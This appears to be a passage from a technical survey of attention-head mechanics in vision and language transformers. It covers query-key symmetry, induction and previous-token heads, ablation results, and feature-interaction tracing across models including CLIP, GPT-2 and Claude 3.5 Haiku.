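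Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the probability that these probes assign two patches of one object to the same object falls roughly exponentially with the distance between the patches, then levels off above zero. This happens with DINO and CLIP models, three families of probes and two datasets. The probes also do worse on large objects and confuse different objects of the same class more often than objects of different classes. Some of what looks like knowledge of objects is therefore local coherence, which heads could produce by attending to neighbouring patches without comparing content. But the probability stays above zero even for distant patches, which suggests that nearness is only part of the explanation.

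### Query-query and key-key attention in CLIP

Researchers who use CLIP to outline objects have changed its heads so that each patch attends more to patches similar to it. Although CLIP learns from whole images, it can also label regions. A program compares each patch's final vector with text vectors for phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and assigns the closest label. This works poorly with the original attention in the last layer. *SCLIP* (2023) attributes the problem to patch vectors that contain much the same information about the whole image wherever the patch is.

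SCLIP replaces the last layer's attention with correlations between patches. Methods of this kind compare queries with queries or keys with keys, without any new training. GEM, a related method, also compares values with values. Query-query attention replaces M with W_qW_qᵀ, the matrix of a head with equal query and key weights, so it makes every head favour similar tokens. *ResCLIP* (2024) reports that patch features from such methods follow an image's layout better than those from the original last layer. It also describes NACLIP, which combines key-key attention with a preference for neighbouring patches.

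If the original heads already matched similar patches, replacing their matrices in this way should make little difference. The improvement is therefore evidence against the token-similarity reading for the last layer of CLIP. But it does not show that the original heads attend mainly to dissimilar patches. They might all attend to the same few sinks, for example, and query-query attention could help just because it does not use the keys that mark those sinks.

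MaskCLIP helps to separate these explanations with a simpler change. It removes the query-key interaction in the last layer and keeps only the values, so patches no longer mix there. According to *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026), researchers now widely use this version as a baseline. Any improvement over the original attention that MaskCLIP also achieves comes from preventing harmful mixing. Query-query or key-key attention would have to outperform MaskCLIP to show that mixing similar patches is useful.

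CLIP's training, like that of DINO and the original ViT, uses only the class token's final state, so it doesn't teach the heads in the last layer how patches should attend to one another. Poor results from using that layer's patch outputs to outline objects are therefore weak evidence about heads whose patch outputs matter during training.

In earlier layers, the patches affect the result because later layers use their outputs. *ResCLIP* finds that the original query-key attention in these intermediate layers reflects where objects are, and uses it to repair attention in the last layer. Ordinary query-key heads in CLIP can therefore help to locate objects even when their query and key weights differ. Their matrices could do this by matching similar patches, connecting different parts of an object or favouring nearby positions, but the object maps alone do not show which.

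## Studies of attention heads in autoregressive language models

Many attention heads in causal language models match similar information, but the similarity is often between different parts of the two token vectors. For example, a head may compare the current word with the word before each earlier token. Comparing whole vectors would miss this match, as do the symmetry score s and the weighted singular-vector cosine.

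### Heads named after their behaviour

Much of the work on single heads in language models builds on *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage and colleagues (2021). They analysed the query-key matrix M, which determines where a head attends, separately from the product of its value and output weights, which determines what it copies. In small models with only attention layers, they found heads that work together to continue repeated text. Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that such heads form abruptly during training, just as models become much better at using earlier text to predict later tokens. Wang and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and sorted the heads involved by their role.

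The table lists the types of heads that matter most here.

| Type of head | Where it attends | What query and key have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | The token one position back | Neighbouring positions |
| Duplicate-token | An earlier copy of the current token | The same word |
| Induction | The token after an earlier copy of the current token | The query's word is also the word before the key |
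| Role-linking | For example, from a verb to its subject | Sometimes a shared property, such as being plural |

Induction heads rely on previous-token heads. In the text "Aunt Sally smiled. Aunt", a previous-token head in an early layer copies information about "Aunt" to the position of "Sally". An induction head in a later layer then attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", which makes the model more likely to predict "Sally" as the next word. Of the four types, only duplicate-token heads directly fit the token-similarity reading.

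### An induction head in four coordinates

Suppose each token's vector stores the token's word in the first two coordinates and the preceding word in the last two. Let "Aunt" be (1, 0), "Sally" (0, 1) and "smiled" (−1, 0), and ignore the full stop. The first "Aunt" has no preceding word, so its vector is (1, 0, 0, 0). The second "Aunt" follows "smiled", so its vector is (1, 0, −1, 0).

The induction matrix M compares the query's own word with the key's preceding word, and the duplicate-token matrix D compares the two tokens' own words:

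xᵀMy = x₁y₃ + x₂y₄ and xᵀDy = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂.

M has the rows (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1) and two rows of zeros. D has the rows (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and two rows of zeros. With the second "Aunt" as the query, the raw scores are:

| Key token | Vector | Cosine with the query | Induction score | Duplicate-token score | Score from the symmetric part of M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aunt | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.71 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
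| Sally | (0, 1, 1, 0) | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| smiled | (−1, 0, 0, 1) | −0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Aunt (the query) | (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The induction head gives its highest score to "Sally", although the vector of "Sally" points away from the query. Multiplying M by 4 sharpens the attention, so that "Sally" receives 96% of the weight (without the division by √d_h).

Both measures are 0 for the induction head, even though it matches identical words as exactly as the duplicate-token head does. Its matrix M moves the last two coordinates of a vector into the first two and discards the rest, so M² = 0 and therefore s = 0. The diagonal of M contains only zeros, so the trace and the weighted cosine are also 0. The duplicate-token head's matrix D has Tr(D) = Tr(D²) = ‖D‖² = 2 and two singular values of 1, so it scores 1 on both measures.

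The two matrices differ only in which half of the key vector they read the word from. If the two halves of every key vector were swapped, D would give the scores that M gives now. A directional matrix can therefore match different parts of two representations by similarity. A one-way link from "is" to "France" involves no such match, but it also has s = 0 and a weighted cosine of 0, so neither measure distinguishes the two cases.

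The last column of the table shows what the direction of M contributes. The symmetric part of M averages two comparisons: the query's word with the word before the key, and the word before the query with the key's word. The token just before the query always matches on the second comparison, so "Sally" and "smiled" tie at 0.5, and with the same factor of 4 each receives 49% of the attention. The skew-symmetric part subtracts the second comparison instead of adding it, which breaks the tie. In a larger space where all words have perpendicular vectors, the skew-symmetric part alone would be enough for induction, since it would give "Sally" 0.5, "smiled" −0.5 and the other tokens 0.

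### Symmetry in heads with known behaviour

Real induction heads are more symmetric than this example. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* scores all 144 heads of GPT-2 small for the behaviours above and compares these scores with two properties of M: the size of its skew-symmetric part relative to M, and the share of its eigenvalues that are positive, weighted by size. The eigenvalues add up to the trace, so this share is related to the weighted cosine. In GPT-2, the share also has a correlation of 0.96 with how strongly word embeddings match themselves.

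| Behaviour | Correlation with relative size of the skew-symmetric part | Correlation with share of positive eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0.47 | −0.63 |
| Duplicate-token | −0.59 | 0.59 |
| Induction | −0.50 | 0.57 |

*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* preregistered the prediction that induction heads would be directional. According to the paper, an induction head's own matrix can be symmetric because the head compares the current word with content that a previous-token head has already moved. To check this connection, the study measured how well each earlier head's output matrix lines up with an induction head's M. GPT-2's head 4.11 (layer 4, head 11, counting from 0), a known previous-token head, ranked first among all earlier heads (60 or 72, depending on the induction head) for each of the three induction heads tested.

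This is good evidence that the two types of heads are connected, but it doesn't explain the symmetry, because the induction head in the four-coordinate example also depends on moved content and its s is 0. M could become symmetric if the previous-token head stored the preceding word in nearly the same directions as the token's own word. The induction head could then use an ordinary similarity match, but it would also attend to earlier copies of the current word. Some heads may act as both duplicate-token and induction heads, which would also make the correlations for the two types similar. Comparing the directions in which GPT-2 stores the current and the preceding word would test this explanation.

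#### Previous-token heads and position encoding

Previous-token heads match positions, and how they do so depends on the position encoding. With learned position vectors, a head can match neighbouring positions because their vectors are similar. This is also a similarity match, but it does not depend on the words. With rotary encoding, a head can use the rotation instead.

*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* finds traces of this difference in the eigenvalues. A non-symmetric matrix can have complex eigenvalues, whose imaginary parts indicate rotation. The study ranked all the heads in each of seven models by the relative size of these imaginary parts, then checked where the five strongest previous-token heads ranked.

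| Position scheme | Models | Median percentile of the five strongest previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Learned position vectors | GPT-2, OPT-1.3B, GPT-Neo-1.3B | 14 to 23 |
| ALiBi, which lowers scores with distance | BLOOM-1b1 | 26 |
| Rotary | Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B, LLaMA3-8B | 79 to 89 |

The two groups do not overlap. With only seven models, a split this clean would occur by chance 1 time in 35, so testing more model families would make the result more secure. The split is consistent with position encoding affecting the symmetry of M at least as much as the causal mask does.

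The study also followed two Pythia models through training. All heads started with the eigenvalues of random matrices. Previous-token behaviour and the rotational pattern of the heads that show it both appeared between steps 512 and 1,000. Over the rest of training, most other heads lost much of their rotation, while the previous-token heads kept theirs. A head whose M resembles a random matrix in these measures can therefore have a precise function.

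### Removing one part of the matrix

Jamil and Kapadia (2026), in *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention*, removed either the symmetric or the skew-symmetric part from every head of GPT-2 Large at once, without retraining. They split each text's raw scores, rather than M itself, into these parts. The table gives the resulting perplexity on WikiText-2 and the increase in loss it implies.

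| Scores the model keeps | Perplexity | Increase in loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 14.1 | 0 |
| Symmetric part only | 985 | 4.2 |
| Skew-symmetric part only | 12,034 | 6.7 |

Removing the symmetric part does more damage, but both altered models are useless. Truncating each part instead of removing it shows the difference more clearly. When Jamil and Kapadia kept only the 8 strongest singular modes of the symmetric scores, perplexity rose to 88. The same cut to the skew-symmetric scores raised it only to 18. With 32 modes, perplexity was 15.2 for the symmetric cut and 14.6 for the skew-symmetric cut.

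Part of the damage comes from the procedure, which averages each raw score with its reverse. Some terms in the raw score depend only on the query token, and softmax normally cancels them. Averaging turns them into terms that depend on the key token, which affect attention. It also halves the terms that originally depended only on the key token, such as those that produce attention sinks. The perplexity of 985 therefore probably overstates how much GPT-2 Large depends on directional comparisons between tokens.

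Jamil and Kapadia also measured the sizes of the symmetric and skew-symmetric parts of the scores on six short texts in five models. The skew-symmetric part was larger in only 48 of GPT-2 Large's 720 heads. The median ratio of skew-symmetric to symmetric size was 0.39 in Pythia-410M, below 0.7 in the GPT-2 models and about 0.7 in BERT-base. BERT-base's scores on these texts were therefore no more symmetric than the causal models', although Saponati and colleagues found in their survey that its weights are more symmetric than GPT-2's.

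However, the ratios measured on text could partly reflect the size of a constant in each model's scores. Adding the same constant to every score enlarges the symmetric part without changing the attention. Token vectors in these models share a large common component, which produces such a constant. Subtracting this constant before splitting the scores would make the comparison fairer.

#### Single heads in GPT-2

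*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* removes either the symmetric or the skew-symmetric part of M from one head at a time in GPT-2 small. The resulting increases in loss on ordinary text, summed over all heads, are 2.60 for the symmetric part and 0.39 for the skew-symmetric part. Removing the skew-symmetric part from any single head increases the loss by no more than 0.02.

On repeated text, however, removing the skew-symmetric part from induction head 5.1 raised the loss on an induction task from 0.21 to 1.77. Removing it from previous-token head 4.11 raised the loss by about half. The four-coordinate example would predict the effect on head 5.1, because the example's symmetric part alone cannot distinguish "Sally" from "smiled". But the same change to two other well-known induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9, raised the loss by only about 0.03 each. These heads may match words in a more symmetric way,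 or other heads may compensate for the removal.

Neither the relative size of a head's skew-symmetric part nor the eigenvalue measures predicted whether the head depended on that part. The symmetry score s is therefore a poor guide to whether a head's function depends on direction.

In models with rotary encoding, direction can also enter outside M. The raw score at a given distance contains cosine terms, which are the same whichever token comes first, and sine terms, which change sign. The study removed the sine terms from each head in turn:

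| Model | Most affected head | Its rank as a previous-token head | Induction loss before | Induction loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 5.2 | 1 of 384 | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.11 | 1 of 384 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 14.26 | 2 of 1,024 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

At least 92% of the heads in each model changed the loss by less than 0.01. Direction is essential to a few heads in these models, but an average over all heads would not show this.

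#### Models trained with only one part

A trained model's dependence on one part of M does not show that every model needs that part. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* describes small two-layer models that had to learn induction because the rule linking each token to the next changed with every sequence. In some of them, a penalty kept M almost perfectly symmetric. The penalised models all learned the task, but more slowly than the unrestricted ones. They took 1,740 steps instead of 600 with learned position vectors, and about 1.7 times as long with rotary encoding. A symmetric M can, for instance, avoid the tie between "Sally" and "smiled" if it also lowers the scores of neighbouring positions.

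Jamil and Kapadia trained decoders with the opposite restriction. In their 125-million-parameter model, the scores between different tokens are purely skew-symmetric, and each token receives an extra penalty for attending to itself. The model reached a perplexity of 31.1, compared with 27.9 for an ordinary decoder. Its heads cannot give a high score to a token whose whole vector is nearly the same as the query's, because a skew-symmetric matrix gives every vector a score of 0 with itself. They can still match the query's word with the word before a key, as the skew-symmetric half of the induction matrix does. Matching whole vectors therefore helps a language model of this size but is not essential.

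### Links between words with different roles

A head that connects a verb with its subject has to link different kinds of words, but it can also use a property they share. Suppose the three coordinates of a token stand for being a verb, being a noun, and number (1 for plural, −1 for singular). Let M link the query's verb coordinate to the key's noun coordinate, and number to number, each with a strength of 1. In "the dogs near the cat are", the query "are" is (1, 0, 1), and its raw scores are:

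| Key token | Vector | From the verb-noun link | From the number match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| cat | (0, 1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| are | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The head needs both components, and similarity matching is only half of what it does. Without the number match, "are" would score the same with "dogs" as with "cat", and without the verb-noun link, "are" would score as high with itself as with "dogs". M has a symmetry score and a weighted cosine of 0.5.

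Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, found that an earlier word can change a language model's predictions through its effect on the model's internal vector for a later word. They put a noun before a verb, as in "students, are", and saved the vector for the verb. They then inserted this vector into prompts that contained the verb without the noun, and measured how much the predictions changed. Nouns generally changed the prediction for the verb form that agrees with them more than the prediction for the other form. Similarly, words for people or animals changed the prediction for "who" more than for "which", and male names changed the prediction for "he" more than for "she".

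These tests measure the combined effect of attention and feed-forward layers, so they cannot show which head or which part of M is responsible. The word pairs also lack sentence structure. The tests do show that a shared property can influence how much information passes between words with different roles.

The direction of the transfer also matters. Cho and colleagues placed 800 words in the same 128 sentence templates and compared each word's internal vectors across the sentences. The vectors of words that influence predictions little by themselves, such as pronouns, changed more with context than those of specific words, such as famous names. In their account, vague words tend to receive information and specific words tend to supply it. A head that transfers information this way would likely link "he" to "Newton" more strongly than "Newton" to "he", even though it also matches their gender.

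### Singular modes in language models

Several studies have used singular modes to study language models, mostly to find connections between heads. For example, *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) decomposes each head's query-key and value-output matrices and looks for single modes that line up with the weights of a later head. Duplicate-token head 3.0 sends information to later inhibition heads mainly through two of its modes. Inhibition heads make the model less likely to predict names that have already appeared twice, as "John" does in the sentence about Mary and John.

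*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) proposes that a head usually needs only a few modes of M to attend to a particular token, but that heads that detect identical tokens are probably an exception and use most or all of their modes. This is plausible because a head can detect a plural noun with one direction but needs many to distinguish thousands of words. A duplicate-token head could therefore use many modes to compare words and only a few to pass on the result.

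Cho and colleagues treat the singular vectors as gates. Information passes only if the query token and the key token activate the same mode of M and the key token also activates a mode of the value-output matrix. They find that certain words have larger components along the value-output directions, which makes these words stronger sources of information. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) also connects the singular vectors of heads with features that models represent.

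No one appears to have published the weighted cosine for a causal language model. The closest substitute is the share of positive eigenvalues in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, which uses the same sign convention but does not measure the angle between the two directions of a mode. Pan and colleagues found that the weighted cosine tends to fall with depth in image models, but this remains untested in language models.

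### Tracing feature interactions

Numbers such as s summarise a whole matrix, whereas newer methods identify the information that a head matches in a particular text. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) does this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a token vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. People can often label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

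If fᵢ are the feature directions, aᵢ their strengths in the query token x, and bⱼ their strengths in the key token y, then

x = Σᵢ aᵢfᵢ + r and y = Σⱼ bⱼfⱼ + r′,

where r and r′ contain a constant bias and whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Multiplying out the raw score gives

xᵀMy = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ(fᵢᵀMfⱼ) + terms with r or r′.

Each term in the double sum is the contribution of one query feature and one key feature. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features raised or lowered the score. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to the links between features in neighbouring layers, to find the heads that matter for the model's answer.

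They applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models. The table gives some of the interactions they found.

| Task | Query side | Key side | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting "Sally" with the preceding "Aunt" | First name | Title before a name | Different roles |
| Continuing "Aunt Mary" with "Sue" | "Mary" | Token after "Mary" | Same word, stored differently |
| Continuing "Aunt Mary" with "Sue" | Name of an aunt or uncle | Name of an aunt or uncle | Same feature |
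| Checking that a banana is yellow | Yellow | Banana | Object and its property |
| Answering a multiple-choice question | Constant bias, among other things | Correct answer | Little or no comparison |

In the "Aunt Mary" example, the same heads combine a standard induction match with ordinary similarity. The two interactions contribute separately, since "Mary" on the query side does not interact strongly with the aunt-or-uncle feature on the key side. The previous-token step involves content as well as position, since the heads that connect "Sally" to "Aunt" respond to a first name on one side and a title on the other. Kamath and colleagues did not analyse the role of position in this example.

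Interventions support several of these explanations. In the text about Aunt Sally, the researchers reduced the aunt-or-uncle feature at the position of "Sally", but only in the attention calculation. Claude then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This required altering 3% to 10% of the model's heads, possibly because later heads compensate when earlier ones fail. When the researchers froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many heads.

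#### Heads for matching and mismatching properties

The banana example is the most relevant to similarity. When Claude is asked whether a banana is yellow, it uses "concordance heads", which attend from the colour to "banana" if the two fit together. If the colour in the question is red, "discordance heads" attend to "banana" because the two do not fit. Replacing the yellow feature with a red one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

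Kamath and colleagues also found that the eigenvalues of M tend to be positive in concordance heads and negative in discordance heads. If the positive ones dominate, the trace is positive and so is the weighted cosine. This fits the idea that concordance heads match tokens by their similarity on selected features. The vector for "banana" probably contains something about being yellow, so it can agree with the vector for "yellow" in the directions that the head compares, even though the words mean different things. A discordance head works like a head that repels similar tokens, and it uses this repulsion to detect errors.

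The same heads helped check the sum 18 + 5 = 23. Features for numbers separated by intervals of 5 interacted with features for the second number in the sum. The heads therefore seem to check for agreement in more than one subject, although a few prompts are not enough to establish what they do in general.

#### Limits of the method

Tracing explains the raw score at one pair of positions, but the attention weight also depends on the scores at all other positions. A head may attend to a token mainly because something lowered the scores of other tokens, and finding such effects still requires manual inspection. Errors in the autoencoders also hide some connections. In the multiple-choice example, these errors prevented the researchers from fully explaining how Claude recognises the correct answer.

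A feature's label describes when the feature is active, and two features with different labels may still have similar directions. The published examples therefore do not show whether, for instance, the "first name" and "title before a name" features are perpendicular. The cosine between their directions would show this, and comparing fᵢᵀMfⱼ with fⱼᵀMfᵢ would show whether the link between them is directional.

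### Contrastive covariances

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, an ICML 2026 paper by Lee, Belinkov, Viégas and Wattenberg, starts from a feature that the researchers choose in advance. To find where a head represents a category such as fruit, they collect queries q that ask for fruit, keys k⁺ from fruits in a list, and keys k⁻ from other items. They average the products of queries and keys for each group and subtract:

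ΔC = average of q(k⁺)ᵀ − average of q(k⁻)ᵀ.

Influences common to both groups cancel in ΔC, leaving what depends on the match. The singular value decomposition of ΔC gives the directions that carry the feature, separately for queries and keys. The number of singular values needed to reach 99% of the squared Frobenius norm estimates how many dimensions the feature uses.

The researchers first tested the method on a small attention head trained to retrieve a label from one of 16 tokens. Each token contained two hidden variables and a label. The query token encoded the correct token's hidden variables in different random directions, so comparing whole vectors was of little use. The head had to learn that two different codes represented the same information, and it reached 99% accuracy in most settings. It is a trained counterpart to the four-coordinate induction head, which also compares the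 same information stored in different places.

The method recovered the correct number of dimensions as long as the head had enough room for both variables. Without enough room, the head stored them in overlapping directions, and the estimates became unreliable.

#### Categories and bindings in large models

The researchers then studied heads in LLaMA3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen3-4B Instruct that attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. Using 2,000 prompts, they found that each of five categories, including fruits, animals and vehicles, needed only one dimension in the LLaMA heads. Queries and keys for the same category aligned in the resulting space. Swapping two keys' components in this space moved much of the attention from one item to the other, far more than swapping their components in five random dimensions. Some attention did not move, so the heads must also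 use other information.

Another experiment used texts that assign objects to boxes, such as "the jam is in box Z", and then ask where an object is. The researchers separated two ways of finding the right box:

| What the head matches | Typical number of dimensions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Order of mention | 2 or 3 | The question concerns the object mentioned second, so the head attends to the second box |
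| Identity of the object | 9 or 10 | The question concerns jam, so the head attends to the box linked with jam |

Changing either component moved part of the attention to another box, and changing both moved most of it. The match on identity resembles an induction head's match, because the box label must carry information about an object mentioned elsewhere, and comparing only the words "jam" and "Z" would not produce a match.

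Researchers can also divide the raw scores into an order component, an identity component and a remainder. In one example, the order component wrongly raised the score of one box, and the identity component wrongly raised the score of another. The final attention weights might hide these errors. If the two components overlap, the split depends on which one the researchers remove first.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* acknowledges that the method finds only features for which researchers can construct matching and non-matching examples. The features they define may also differ from the units the model uses. The results come from heads selected for performing the tasks, so they don't show how common such matches are among all heads.

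A head must align queries and keys to produce high scores, whether or not the original token vectors are similar, so this alignment alone does not show token similarity. To test for similarity, one could trace the directions back through the query and key weights. If u is a query direction and v the matching key direction in ΔC, the corresponding token directions are W_q u and W_k v. A cosine near 1 between them would mean that the head compares the same part of both token vectors, while a cosine near 0 would mean that it finds the same information in different parts, as the induction head does with "Aunt".
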